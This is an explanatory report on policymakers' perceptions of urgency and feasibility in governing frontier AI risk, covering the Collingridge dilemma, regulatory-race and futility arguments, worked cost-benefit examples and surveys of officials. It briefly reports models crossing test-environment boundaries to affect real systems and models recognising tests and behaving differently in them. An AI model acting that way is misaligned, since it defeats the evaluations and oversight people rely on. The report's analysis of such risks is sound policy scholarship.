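# Policymakers' perceptions of feasibility and urgency in responding to frontier AI risk

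## What judging urgency and feasibility means

Whether a government acts on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence depends partly on whether its policymakers think action is urgent and feasible. Perceived urgency is the belief that action must come soon to make a difference. Perceived feasibility is the belief that a government can adopt and enforce a measure and that the measure will be effective. An official who worries about AI may still do nothing because she thinks there is plenty of time, that it is already too late, or that any rule would fail. Researchers have mostly studied these beliefs one at a time and under overlapping names, so the evidence is hard to interpret without clear definitions.

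### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the firms that build them. A general-purpose system handles many kinds of task, such as writing software or answering scientific questions. The boundary moves as systems improve, and writers draw it differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, treats frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines it by capability, but includes specialised models, as well as agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent's tools and permissions can affect whether it counts as frontier AI under this definition.

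Lawmakers need a threshold that a company can check in advance. The National Law Review explains that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and places its heaviest duties on developers whose revenue exceeds a set level. Legislators excluded models below the compute threshold, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A small but very capable model could therefore count as frontier AI under the first two definitions but fall outside the law.

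The Californian threshold is measured in compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Compute is expensive, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. This cost is one cause of firm dominance, the lead of a few companies in AI capability, compute, capital, talent or expertise. Open-weight models counteract this dominance because others can download and run their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. However, a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

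Misuse and loss of control are two of the three risks that recur in the policy debate. Criminals and state-backed groups already misuse AI in cyberattacks, and several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The World Internet Conference has since pointed to cases from the summer of 2026 in which models crossed the intended boundaries of test environments and affected real systems. Those incidents don't meet the definition, but they make the risk less hypothetical than it was in February.

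Concentration of power, the third risk, can arise without a malfunction or a criminal actor. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes it as AI-driven accumulation of power and resources by particular groups, especially those that own or can use powerful systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an extreme case in which one country, one company or even one person holds almost all power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Similarly, a firm's dominance of a market may or may not lead to concentrated political power.

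### Who decides

Legislators pass statutes and approve budgets. Ministers and heads of government choose which proposals reach them, and officials draft the details and enforce the laws. Much of this happens below the national level. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, observed that California Governor Gavin Newsom filled a gap left by the US Congress when he signed SB 53. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* that the city of Seattle's guidelines influenced Washington state law. In the European Union, the European Commission proposes legislation and houses the AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act.

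Voters seldom choose particular measures, but they elect the people who do, and politicians form views about what voters will reward. Opinion polls are therefore relevant to policymakers' perceptions, although a poll of the public cannot replace a survey of ministers.

### Four beliefs

A person who supports a measure against an AI risk may hold any of four beliefs: that the risk is serious, that action is needed soon, that the measure would work, and that institutions will carry it out. The second is perceived urgency. The third is response efficacy, the part of perceived feasibility concerned with whether the measure would reduce the risk if carried out. The fourth is institutional confidence, or trust that the responsible bodies will adopt and enforce the measure. Perceived feasibility also covers whether those bodies are able to do so, for instance whether they have the legal powers and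 the inspectors. Someone with little institutional confidence may still consider a measure feasible, because a regulator that has the powers and inspectors to enforce a law can still fail to enforce it.

Urgency differs from seriousness, though the two are easy to confuse because alarming risks tend to feel pressing. The World Internet Conference judges urgency by the harm already occurring, how fast harm spreads and how much time is left to intervene. It judges potential consequences by their reach, duration and reversibility. Under this scheme, fast-spreading harms with local effects call for quick containment. Wide effects that build up slowly, as they may in employment or education, leave time for monitoring and adjustment. The scheme describes situations rather than beliefs, but it shows why a person can reasonably rate a risk high on urgency and low on seriousness, or the reverse.

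A hypothetical official, Marta, advises a minister on a bill that would require outside testing of new models before release. She might think an AI-assisted pandemic would be a catastrophe but expect no system to be capable of assisting one for fifteen years. She would then consider the risk serious without thinking the bill is needed soon. Or she might expect only modest harm, mostly fraud, but want some rule this session because scams spread quickly and the industry is about to settle on a weak test of its own. She would then feel urgency without great alarm, and she may be unsure that this bill would help. She could also be certain that the tests would catch every dangerous model but doubt that dangerous models are coming. Or she might trust the regulator to run each test on schedule but think the tests worthless, because models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Bengio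 and colleagues give some support to this last doubt, reporting that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use.

Survey questions usually measure one or two of the four. Hatz and colleagues asked local officials separately about AI's expected effects, whether government should regulate it, which policies would be beneficial and whether they felt informed enough to decide. An official who calls a safety rule beneficial is expressing something close to response efficacy, but not whether they expect anyone to enforce the rule. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, had European experts rate possible developments for both desirability and probability. The experts considered some of the developments they most wanted much less likely. A low probability rating is ambiguous because it can reflect distrust of institutions, technical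 difficulty or politics.

An agency's existence doesn't show that officials have confidence in it, since they may trust a poorly equipped regulator or distrust a well-equipped one. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries' readiness from public information and found them stronger in institutions than in verification and accountability. That finding is evidence about the countries' arrangements, not about officials' confidence in them.

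### Too early, too late and futile

Marta may advise her minister against a bill this year for at least three reasons that have little to do with how serious she thinks the risk is. She may think the bill is premature. She may think it would have worked earlier but no longer can, which is a too-late judgement. Or she may think it would not work no matter when it was passed, which is a futility judgement.

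| Judgement | Would the measure have worked earlier? | Would it work now? | What might change the official's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too early | Too little was known to say | Perhaps, but the evidence is too thin to choose well | Evidence of harm, or of which measures help |
| Too late | Yes | No | A point where control is still possible |
| Futile | No | No | A credible way to make the measure work |

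The first two judgements reflect an old problem. About half a century ago, the technology policy scholar David Collingridge observed that a new technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify control, and that control is expensive and slow once the harms are plain. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, applies this to AI. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench ineffective measures, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. There may be no point in between when the evidence is good and control is still easy, so an official can go from "too early" to "too late" without ever having thought the time was right. Both complaints came up when Ojanen and colleagues consulted experts. One expert said that many people saw the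 AI Act as rushed and too early even after years of drafting, and there was also a warning that waiting for wide adoption might let the market settle into an unsafe state that is harder to change.

People who judge that it is too late to act are often right about one thing but wrong about the next. A rule requiring safeguards before release comes too late for an open-weight model that has already been released, but it can still apply to the developer's next model. It is therefore useful to ask anyone who says "too late" exactly what has escaped control.

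Futility judgements do not depend on the date. The most common reason for judging a restriction futile is that the research would move to another country. According to an essay in Just Security, no major jurisdiction had banned research towards general AI, either because the threat did not seem immediate or because a ban might push the work elsewhere. The first reason amounts to "too early" and the second to "futile", but a count of bans would not distinguish them. New evidence of danger would answer only the first reason. Answering the second requires an argument about how other countries would behave, such as the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which holds that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interest.

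These judgements often reflect a broader idea, the inevitability claim, which is that AI development will follow its course whatever governments do. At a US Senate hearing examined in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". The word "already" suggests a missed chance, though listeners can take the sentence to mean that there never was one. The inevitability claim does not rule out every measure. The US state policy reports examined in *Regulating AI* (2026) frequently presented AI as unavoidable and still gave government the job of reducing its risks, but they largely left out the option of slowing or refusing adoption. Bengio and colleagues reject the inevitability claim and say that the path of general-purpose AI "is not fixed".

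Disliking a measure is different from judging it futile. Officials can think a rule would work soon enough and still oppose it because it would cost too much or drive investment away. They may, however, find it easier to say in public that it won't work.

### Rules and public money

The evidence concerns decisions to regulate developers and decisions to spend public money on AI capacity. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) applies the political scientist Christopher Hood's four classes of policy instrument to AI. Regulation corresponds to "authority" (formal rules) and spending to "treasure" (economic incentives). The other two classes cover information and the government's own staff and institutions. One statute can use several classes. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents,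 and sets up a framework for CalCompute, a public cloud platform for AI research.

Spending programmes are often called sovereign AI, meaning AI models or infrastructure that a state or region controls itself. Some speakers want a domestic company that trains its own leading models, while others would accept data centres on national soil that run foreign models. A judgement that the money comes too late for the first aim may not apply to the second.

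Beliefs about firm dominance can lead policymakers to opposite decisions about whether to regulate and whether to fund alternatives. A minister who thinks the leading firms are too far ahead to catch may drop a plan for a national model and conclude that regulation is the only option left. Another may conclude from the same lead that the firms are too strong to regulate, and spend money to reduce dependence on them. Policymakers may also worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Just Security's essay suggests that the largest companies call for regulation at least partly because they hope friendly rules will consolidate their position and raise rivals' costs. Someone who shares that suspicion can rate a measure's response efficacy highly as proposed but expect the adopted version to protect incumbents.

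Someone who says "too little, too late" may still believe there is time to act. One expert in the study by Ojanen and colleagues used the phrase to dismiss Europe's current AI investments, but in the same comment asked for a joint laboratory with 100 billion euros over ten years. The expert was complaining mainly about the scale of the investments and had not judged it too late for public investment in general.

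### What the evidence can show

Theory, including formal models of these beliefs, can show how a belief would lead to inaction under stated assumptions, but not how many officials hold it. Surveys can estimate that number, but only for the people sampled and at the time of the survey. This limit matters in this field. Hatz and colleagues surveyed about 500 local US officials in each of 2022 and 2023, and their results can't show what a minister thinks after the incidents of 2026.

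In hearings and interviews, speakers give reasons in their own words. But speakers at a hearing are also performing for voters, colleagues and companies, and interviewees choose what to disclose. The best tool for establishing cause and effect is the survey experiment, which randomly gives respondents different information or wording and compares their answers. If respondents who read that AI is unstoppable show less support for a rule than those who didn't, the text caused the difference, though this doesn't establish whether it would change a vote in parliament.

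Measured gaps between firms, in compute or money for instance, help establish whether the belief that firms dominate is accurate, but not whether anyone holds it. Case studies describe what a government did and when, so they come closest to actual decisions. But elections, lobbying, budgets and foreign pressure usually change at the same time as beliefs, which makes the effect of beliefs hard to isolate.

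In all of these sources, a stated belief does not prove the motive for a decision. A senator who calls a pause unfeasible may be reporting his reason, or he may have decided not to act and found the reason afterwards. Convenience is a plausible influence because, as *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* points out, assuming technological inevitability makes the job of legislating easier. Ojanen and colleagues note that leading AI companies often promote the idea of an AI race and that this rhetoric frequently serves to limit regulatory oversight. Stronger evidence of motive would be a decision that changed when the belief changed and other pressures stayed the same, or private records in which the official gave the same reason before taking a public position.

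## Theories of why action can look too late or futile

Scholars of technology, economics, psychology and political rhetoric have explained why officials might conclude that a measure comes too late or cannot work. Some explanations concern the measure's real prospects, such as how hard a technology is to change once people depend on it. Others concern ways of thinking and arguing that could lead an official to give up on a measure that would have worked.

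### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. A society can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if it knows about them while it can still change the technology. Early on, those effects are hard to foresee because they depend on uses that nobody has developed yet. Once they are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, people have reorganised their work around the technology, and those who profit from it resist changes.

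Collingridge described late control as "costly and slow", not impossible, and he proposed several remedies. He recommended keeping a range of technical options available so that society doesn't rely on one. He also favoured decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistake. Projects that take years to build, tie up a lot of capital and need specialised infrastructure have high control costs. His examples included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument.

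Frontier AI fits that description only in part. Training a leading model takes a great deal of capital and specialised data centres, but a developer can still alter or withdraw a closed model it runs on its own servers, though not an open-weight model it has released. How hard a model is to control therefore depends partly on how its developer releases it, which a government can regulate beforehand. Just Security's essay on AI governance notes a weakness in Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions: a government that counts on correcting its mistakes may act too late.

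*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about four decades of environmental and safety regulation. It concludes that experience refutes the extreme version, in which adequate control is impossible, but that the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread. For example, regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before eventually bringing car pollution under control. The article finds that regulators have generally done best where they could measure a pollutant and already understood how it caused harm.

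Civilian nuclear power is a more surprising success, because Collingridge had seen it as the technology that best illustrated his dilemma. According to the article, engineers could not fully calculate the risk of rare accidents, but there were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. Operators could therefore build in several layers of protection without knowing exactly which they would need. The article cautions that catching up late counts as success only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible, and that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters.

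The same article lists artificial intelligence among its hard cases. The name covers so many activities that a rule aimed at "AI" can easily include harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. Frontier AI is a narrower target. A few companies with large facilities develop most of it, and a similar concentration made nuclear power easier to supervise. But unlike nuclear power, frontier AI lacks broad agreement on strict control, and the companies involved have the means to oppose such control.

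### Regulation as a race

The economist Steven Callander builds that opposition into a verbal model, without equations or data, in *Regulating AI*, a 2025 chapter he presented to a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference. (This is not the study of US state policy reports with the same main title.) Callander assumes that policymakers learn about a technology's harms mainly by seeing it in use, so they learn faster as the industry grows. He also assumes that growth gives the industry political power, because elected officials respond to groups that can deliver votes, campaign money or a persuasive message. The industry then uses this power to shape rules in its favour or block them.

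The race follows from these assumptions. At first, a public-spirited policymaker has the power to regulate but doesn't know which rule would be best. While she waits and learns, the industry grows and gains influence, which reduces her ability to impose a rule. By the time she has identified the right one, she may no longer be able to pass it. Collingridge's dilemma already implied that late control is expensive. Callander adds that the industry growth she learns from also reduces her power to act.

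Callander does not write it this way, but his result can be simplified by supposing that the policymaker knows enough to regulate well once the industry reaches size K, and loses the power to do so once it reaches size P. She can regulate well in time if K is smaller than P. Slowing the industry's growth delays both points but does not change their order, so it would not help by itself. Laboratory testing could lower K by letting her learn more while the industry was still small, but Callander thinks that laboratories reveal little about a technology's effects on society. Companies may know more about the harms than she does, but Callander cites his earlier work with H. Li to show that she would struggle to get this information from firms that hope to profit from AI.

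Both of Callander's proposals amount to raising P. The first is to make it harder for companies to turn market power into political power, for instance by giving authority over AI to an independent agency. He concedes that the industry might capture the agency, but suggests that a new body created for AI would be less vulnerable. The second is to shape the industry's structure without limiting its overall growth. A government might keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those that employ many people and have a popular message, so that no single company has everything it needs to dominate politics.

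Waiting can also make the technology itself harder to change. Companies that enter the market first can lobby for technical standards that favour their own approach. Later entrants then have a reason to copy that approach, even if they have a better one, because a rival design would expose them to political attack.

Callander does not estimate how quickly policymakers learn or the AI industry gains influence, so his model cannot show that the moment for regulation has passed. He describes the problem as hard but not intractable. His account of political power also suggests that a policymaker's position could improve. He counts public sympathy as one source of an interest group's strength, and a company that causes a visible disaster could lose that sympathy while still growing.

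### When a measure stops being worth its cost

A falling chance of success can change a decision even if the official's view of the risk stays the same. Marta, the hypothetical official advising on a bill for outside testing of new models, expects AI incidents to cause a loss of 100 units. The bill would cut the loss by 40 percent if it took effect in time and the regulator enforced it. It costs 5 units whether it works or not. She puts the chance of being in time at 0.5, and the chance of enforcement, if the bill is in time, also at 0.5. The expected benefit is:

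100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10

This is twice the cost, so Marta recommends the bill. The minister then delays for a year, and Marta lowers her estimate of the chance that the bill will come in time to 0.2. The expected benefit falls to 4, so she now advises against it. Her level of worry has not changed, so a survey that measured only worry would miss the change in her advice.

| Marta's beliefs | Expected loss | Chance of being in time | Chance of enforcement | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
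|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | +5 |
| A year later | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 | −1 |
| A year later, but more worried | 150 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 | +1 |
| A year later, with a stronger regulator | 100 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 5.6 | +0.6 |

The figures are invented, but they show how the beliefs interact. The expected loss represents how serious Marta thinks the risk is, the 40 percent is her belief in response efficacy, and the chance of enforcement is her institutional confidence. Because she multiplies the values, one low value can outweigh high values for the rest. With the other figures at their original values, the bill's expected benefit falls below its cost once the chance of being in time drops below 0.25. Marta would set that chance at zero if she were certain it was too late, whereas if she thought action was futile whatever the date, she would set the 40 percent or the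 chance of enforcement at zero.

In the last row, Marta still thinks the bill will probably be too late, but a better regulator makes it worthwhile again, which matters for anyone trying to change her advice. The delay also reduced the expected benefit by 6 units, more than the whole cost of the bill.

### Protection motivation theory

Protection motivation theory predicts that more worry can sometimes weaken the case for the bill, whereas in Marta's arithmetic it always strengthens it. The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed the theory in 1975 to explain how people respond to frightening messages, especially about health, and revised it in 1983. In the theory, people make two kinds of judgement. In threat appraisal, they weigh how severe a danger is and how likely it is to affect them against any rewards of carrying on as before. In coping appraisal, they consider whether the recommended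 action would work (response efficacy), whether they could carry it out themselves (self-efficacy) and what its drawbacks would be for them.

The theory predicts that people who see a serious threat will protect themselves if they think they can cope with it. If they think they cannot, they tend to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or becoming fatalistic. A smoker who learns how deadly smoking is but is sure he could never quit may stop reading about lung cancer and keep smoking.

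An official might react in the same way to a briefing that describes an AI catastrophe vividly but offers no workable response. She could put the subject aside because it is frightening, and later say that nothing could be done. The theory therefore suggests that any warning to policymakers should include evidence about a remedy. On a simple cost-benefit view, the more worried version of Marta in the table should support the bill. On Rogers's view, her extra worry might lead her to avoid it, because she still thinks the bill has only a one-in-ten chance of being timely and enforced. A survey experiment could compare the two predictions by giving some respondents a warning alone and others the same warning with evidence that a measure works.

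Applying the theory to governments requires some caution. Psychologists have mostly used it to study individuals who can protect themselves, whereas a minister acts on behalf of others and depends on legislators, regulators and foreign governments. Self-efficacy covers a person's own abilities, so it doesn't capture a minister's trust in these institutions. Inaction alone also doesn't show that officials are avoiding a subject. A ministry that drops a bill after a frightening report may have correctly concluded that the bill would fail.

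### The futility thesis

Some futility arguments take much the same form whatever the policy. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) studied opposition to civil rights, wider voting rights and the welfare state, and identified three standard arguments against reform. The perversity thesis is that a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing important, because society's deep structures will stay the same. The jeopardy thesis is that a reform, even if desirable, would endanger an earlier achievement.

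Hirschman thought these arguments were attractive because reformers often pursue popular aims. Opponents who attack such an aim directly will lose support, so they endorse it and argue that the proposed action won't achieve it. Someone who opposes AI regulation for commercial reasons can similarly agree that the risks are grave but argue that no rule could reduce them.

Hirschman noted that groups out of power, not only conservatives, generally use perversity and futility arguments against whatever the government is doing. In The American Prospect, he described progressive counterparts. One is that a reform deserves support because it follows the "tide of history", the reverse of the futility thesis. Another is that a desperate situation demands immediate action regardless of the consequences. People who want faster AI development and people who want to restrain it could both use such arguments.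 They could cite inevitability to support a subsidy as easily as to oppose a rule, and cite urgency to help a weak proposal avoid scrutiny.

Some reforms are futile, so recognising a standard argument does not refute it, but recognising it is a reason to ask what exactly would stay the same, and why. Hirschman also observed that it is difficult to claim both that a reform will have no effect and that it will backfire, which is why different critics usually make the two claims. Anyone who makes both claims about the same AI rule needs to explain how they can both be true.

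### Pessimism that fulfils itself

Pessimistic arguments may also help cause the failures they predict. Hirschman gave the example of the many writers who disparaged democracy and parliaments between the late nineteenth century and the years after the First World War. With hindsight, he said, it is easy to argue that they shared responsibility for the collapse of democracy in Italy and Germany, though he acknowledged that this claim might not be fully justified.

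Such a prophecy can work even if everyone is rational. Suppose four governments are considering a shared AI computing centre, which will succeed if at least three of them contribute. Contributing costs each government 10, and each contributor receives a benefit of 30 if the centre succeeds. Governments that stay out pay and receive nothing.

Suppose that one government thinks each of the others will join with probability p, independently of one another. If it joins, the project needs at least two of the other three. The chance of this is:

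3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

Joining brings an expected gain if 30 times the project's chance of success is more than 10, so the chance must be above one third. This requires p to be above about 0.39. At p = 0.5, the chance of success is 0.5, and joining brings an expected gain of 5. At p = 0.3, the chance is 0.216, and joining brings an expected loss of about 3.5.

If all four governments put p at 0.3, none joins. The project fails, and each can say its pessimism was justified. If all four put p at 0.5, they all join and each ends up 20 better off. The technology, costs and benefits are the same in both cases. Failure is therefore weak evidence that the project was unworkable, because a mistaken belief about the other governments could cause it on its own.

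The governments could overcome this kind of pessimism by signing an agreement under which nobody pays unless at least three have signed. A government that signed would no longer risk losing its 10, so it would have reason to join even if it thought the others were unlikely to. Expectations would still affect whether anyone bothered to draft the agreement.

The example deliberately favours cooperation by giving outsiders nothing, whereas many safety measures also benefit countries that don't take part. If outsiders received the 30 too, a government would gain from joining only when its own contribution made the difference, which happens when exactly two of the others join. Joining would then be worthwhile only if p were between about 0.45 and 0.84. Above that range, a government would expect the others to succeed without it and would prefer to stay out. Confidence in other governments can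 make a shared project succeed, but it cannot by itself solve the problem of countries that benefit without contributing.

### The case against controlling AI development

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) makes the most detailed recent argument that some AI regulation cannot work. Steven Koonin, a former US Energy Department official now at the Hoover Institution, a think tank, sets out three obstacles to controlling the development of capable AI worldwide. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, for example in hiring or medicine, but argues that they could not stop everyone in the world from building increasingly capable systems.

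The first obstacle Koonin describes is verification. Nuclear weapons require enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which satellites and inspectors can detect. Biological weapons are harder to find, but companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin argues that AI development leaves no comparable trace. Its methods are public, the chips are on sale, and outsiders cannot tell a training run on rented computers from a weather forecast. The second obstacle is self-interest. Countries tend to keep agreements that require little sacrifice and abandon those that require a lot, as he says they have done with climate targets, and AI also offers military advantages. Finally, AI has so many beneficial uses that a government that held back its development would face opposition from doctors, farmers and teachers as well as from technology companies.

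Koonin writes that certain approaches would be both futile and counterproductive, two claims that Hirschman thought difficult to combine. Koonin argues that an international regime would restrain open democracies, where outsiders can observe compliance, but not secretive authoritarian states. The two claims are consistent because they concern different countries. In his view, the regime would fail to constrain the countries of greatest concern and would hold back their competitors.

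The verification argument is strongest for models that are cheap to train or easy to copy. Koonin says that a bedroom can serve as a laboratory and that somebody could, for example, train a model with 70 billion parameters undetected. But he is writing about frontier models, which cost far more to train than a lone developer could pay. According to an essay in Just Security, inspectors can examine computing hardware because it is physical, and the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. Inspecting hardware wouldn't reveal everything people do with it, but "no observable footprint" overstates the difficulty. The argument could become stronger as training gets cheaper.

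One of Koonin's own recommendations also makes the obstacle look less absolute. He wants the United States to keep its lead at the frontier and to protect the supply chains and trained models on which that lead depends. A lead is worth protecting only if others cannot easily catch up, which means something scarce must be holding them back. Governments may be able to use that scarcity as a point of control. Koonin could reasonably reply that scarcity slows other countries down without giving anyone the power to stop them, but slowing them down is still partial control.

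Self-interest is a real obstacle, as Koonin argues, but it doesn't determine how any given negotiation will end. He acknowledges that non-proliferation efforts slowed the spread of nuclear weapons where the United States and its allies applied sustained pressure. An international agreement also limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Beliefs about self-interest can be self-fulfilling, as in the computing centre example, if countries refuse to sign only because they expect others to cheat. Agreements with good inspection could change those expectations, which is why so much of Koonin's case depends on verification.

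Koonin calls only a comprehensive treaty "futile", and he still recommends other measures. He wants US developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. He supports narrow international agreements, for instance on using AI to design biological weapons, and stronger defences for critical infrastructure. He would also fund research into how models work internally, because progress there could make verification easier.

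### Building capacity while options remain

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) respond to the broader pessimism about regulation, though their essay appeared two months before Koonin's paper and does not discuss it. They argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form this will take, that some government oversight will eventually be necessary, and that building the capacity for it will take years. Anyone who accepts these assumptions has a reason to start preparing before the evidence is conclusive.

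The preparations Winter and Bullock propose are mostly inexpensive for companies. Developers would report test results and incidents to the government, and auditors would check whether they followed their own safety plans. Employees who reported serious dangers would have legal protection. Governments would hire more experts, test models themselves and help developers protect trained models from theft. Winter and Bullock point out that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They would accept almost any cost to taxpayers, because they think even a small chance of improving such a large transition is worth the money. That reasoning depends on their first assumption, which they do not try to defend in the essay.

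Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update. SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The bill's threshold would have become largely obsolete almost at once. They conclude that an agency should set such definitions because it can revise them faster than a legislature can pass a new law. Someone else might conclude from the same episode that regulation can never keep up.

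Winter and Bullock accept Koonin's central claim that a treaty prohibiting frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, and they think it would be bad policy anyway. They dispute that this justifies doing nothing, but Koonin doesn't claim that it does. His confidential records for US developers closely resemble Winter and Bullock's reporting requirements. In practice, they differ mainly in emphasis, since Koonin doubts that much can be prevented, while Winter and Bullock want governments to keep the ability to try.

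In Marta's calculation, building capacity would raise the chances of acting in time and of enforcement. But Winter and Bullock would postpone most binding rules until the need is clear, and Callander's model suggests that by then the industry may be strong enough to block them. A well-staffed agency that knows what to do still needs legal authority. Winter and Bullock's best answer is a conditional rule, which a legislature passes now but which takes effect only after a specified event, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability. Companies could still lobby to repeal it, but they would have to change an existing law rather than just block a new one.

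Winter and Bullock fear that governments would abuse much broader emergency powers, so they do not recommend them. This leaves a gap in their plan, since a sudden crisis might require those powers. They acknowledge this trade-off, which a government would have to settle for itself.

### When a futility judgement is sound

Policymakers are right to judge a measure futile when it depends on something that no version of it could provide. A law ordering the recall of every downloaded copy of an open-weight model would fail whenever a government passed it, because nobody can find all the copies. A treaty that promised to detect all dangerous AI training without inspecting any chips or data centres would fail for a similar reason. These failures would not show that related measures are futile, such as a rule on releasing models in the first place or a treaty with inspections.

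How much an incomplete rule helps depends on the risk. If a single undetected developer could cause a catastrophe on its own, a rule that reached most developers might do little more than delay it. If the harm grows with the number of careless developers, as it may with fraud, a rule that reached most of them would prevent much of it. To show that a rule is futile, a critic must therefore show that the developers who escape it would cause roughly as much harm as there would have been without the rule.

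Koonin's argument gives Marta good reason to think that her testing bill won't restrain foreign developers, so her estimate that it would cut the loss by 40 percent may have been too high. If she lowers the figure to 25 percent and keeps her original odds, the expected benefit is 6.25 and the bill is still worth its cost of 5. At 10 percent, the expected benefit is 2.5, so she should look for a different measure.

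## Surveys of officials and policy experts

Marta's figures are invented, but researchers have asked officials and policy experts related questions in four surveys. Respondents estimated when highly capable AI would arrive, rated measures to reduce its risks, and predicted whether governments would keep up. Many thought some measures would work, but few expected institutions to be ready. However, the surveys differ a great deal in whom they asked and when.

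### Who answered and when

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 111 people completed the survey and that 87 percent of them work or have worked for the US government. Those with government experience had served for a median of ten years. Nearly half of them had worked at the Department of Defense, a third in the Executive Office of the President and 17 percent in Congress. The group includes former under secretaries and retired generals, so it is closer to senior decision-makers than the other three groups.

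IST invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered each a $150 honorarium. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this recruitment method probably over-represents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. Of the respondents, 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey and was IST's partner in the project, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says that its funders do not determine its conclusions, but the funding is still a reason to check the report's summaries against the underlying numbers.

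The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US membership organisation and think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what frontier AI and its governance would look like in 2035. Brandt and Segal published the main results in July 2026 in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the research, according to the questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*. Brandt and Segal describe the respondents only as foreign policy experts, so their answers cannot be treated as the views of serving officials.

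The European survey was a Policy Delphi, which questions experts in several rounds and looks for disagreement as well as consensus. Ojanen and colleagues collected the answers between April and June 2024 and published the survey in December 2025. They invited 203 people, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve people answered both, so the panel had 29 members. Seven worked for the European Commission or the European Parliament, and only three came from industry. With 22 respondents, one changed answer moves a result by almost five percentage points.

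Of the four teams, only Hatz and colleagues are known to have drawn random samples. They surveyed elected officials in US counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. Random sampling makes it easier to generalise from the results, but only to local politicians, and the answers are now more than three years old. Different people answered each year, so the results cannot show whether any individual changed their mind.

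| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | Period the main questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST | April to July 2026 | 111 US national security practitioners | Ten years ahead for loss of control, to 2050 for catastrophe |
| CFR | Published July 2026 | 350 foreign policy experts | To 2035 |
| European Policy Delphi | April to June 2024 | 29 experts, seven of them in EU institutions | To 2030 for global governance, ten years ahead for the pace of AI |
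| Local US officials | 2022 and 2023 | 524 and 504 elected officials | 2025 to 2050 |

### How soon they expect highly capable AI

IST asked when AI would reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median best guess was 2032. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 63 percent of respondents expected it by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains, was 2038, although twenty respondents said it would never arrive. Seventeen people gave early, central and late dates that were out of order, which suggests some found the questions hard to answer.

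The date by which someone expects AGI does not show how urgent they think it is to act. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 may believe that existing laws will be enough, or that a new rule could wait until 2031. The date still limits how long a government can wait if it wants a law in force beforehand, because drafting can take several years, as it did for the EU's AI Act.

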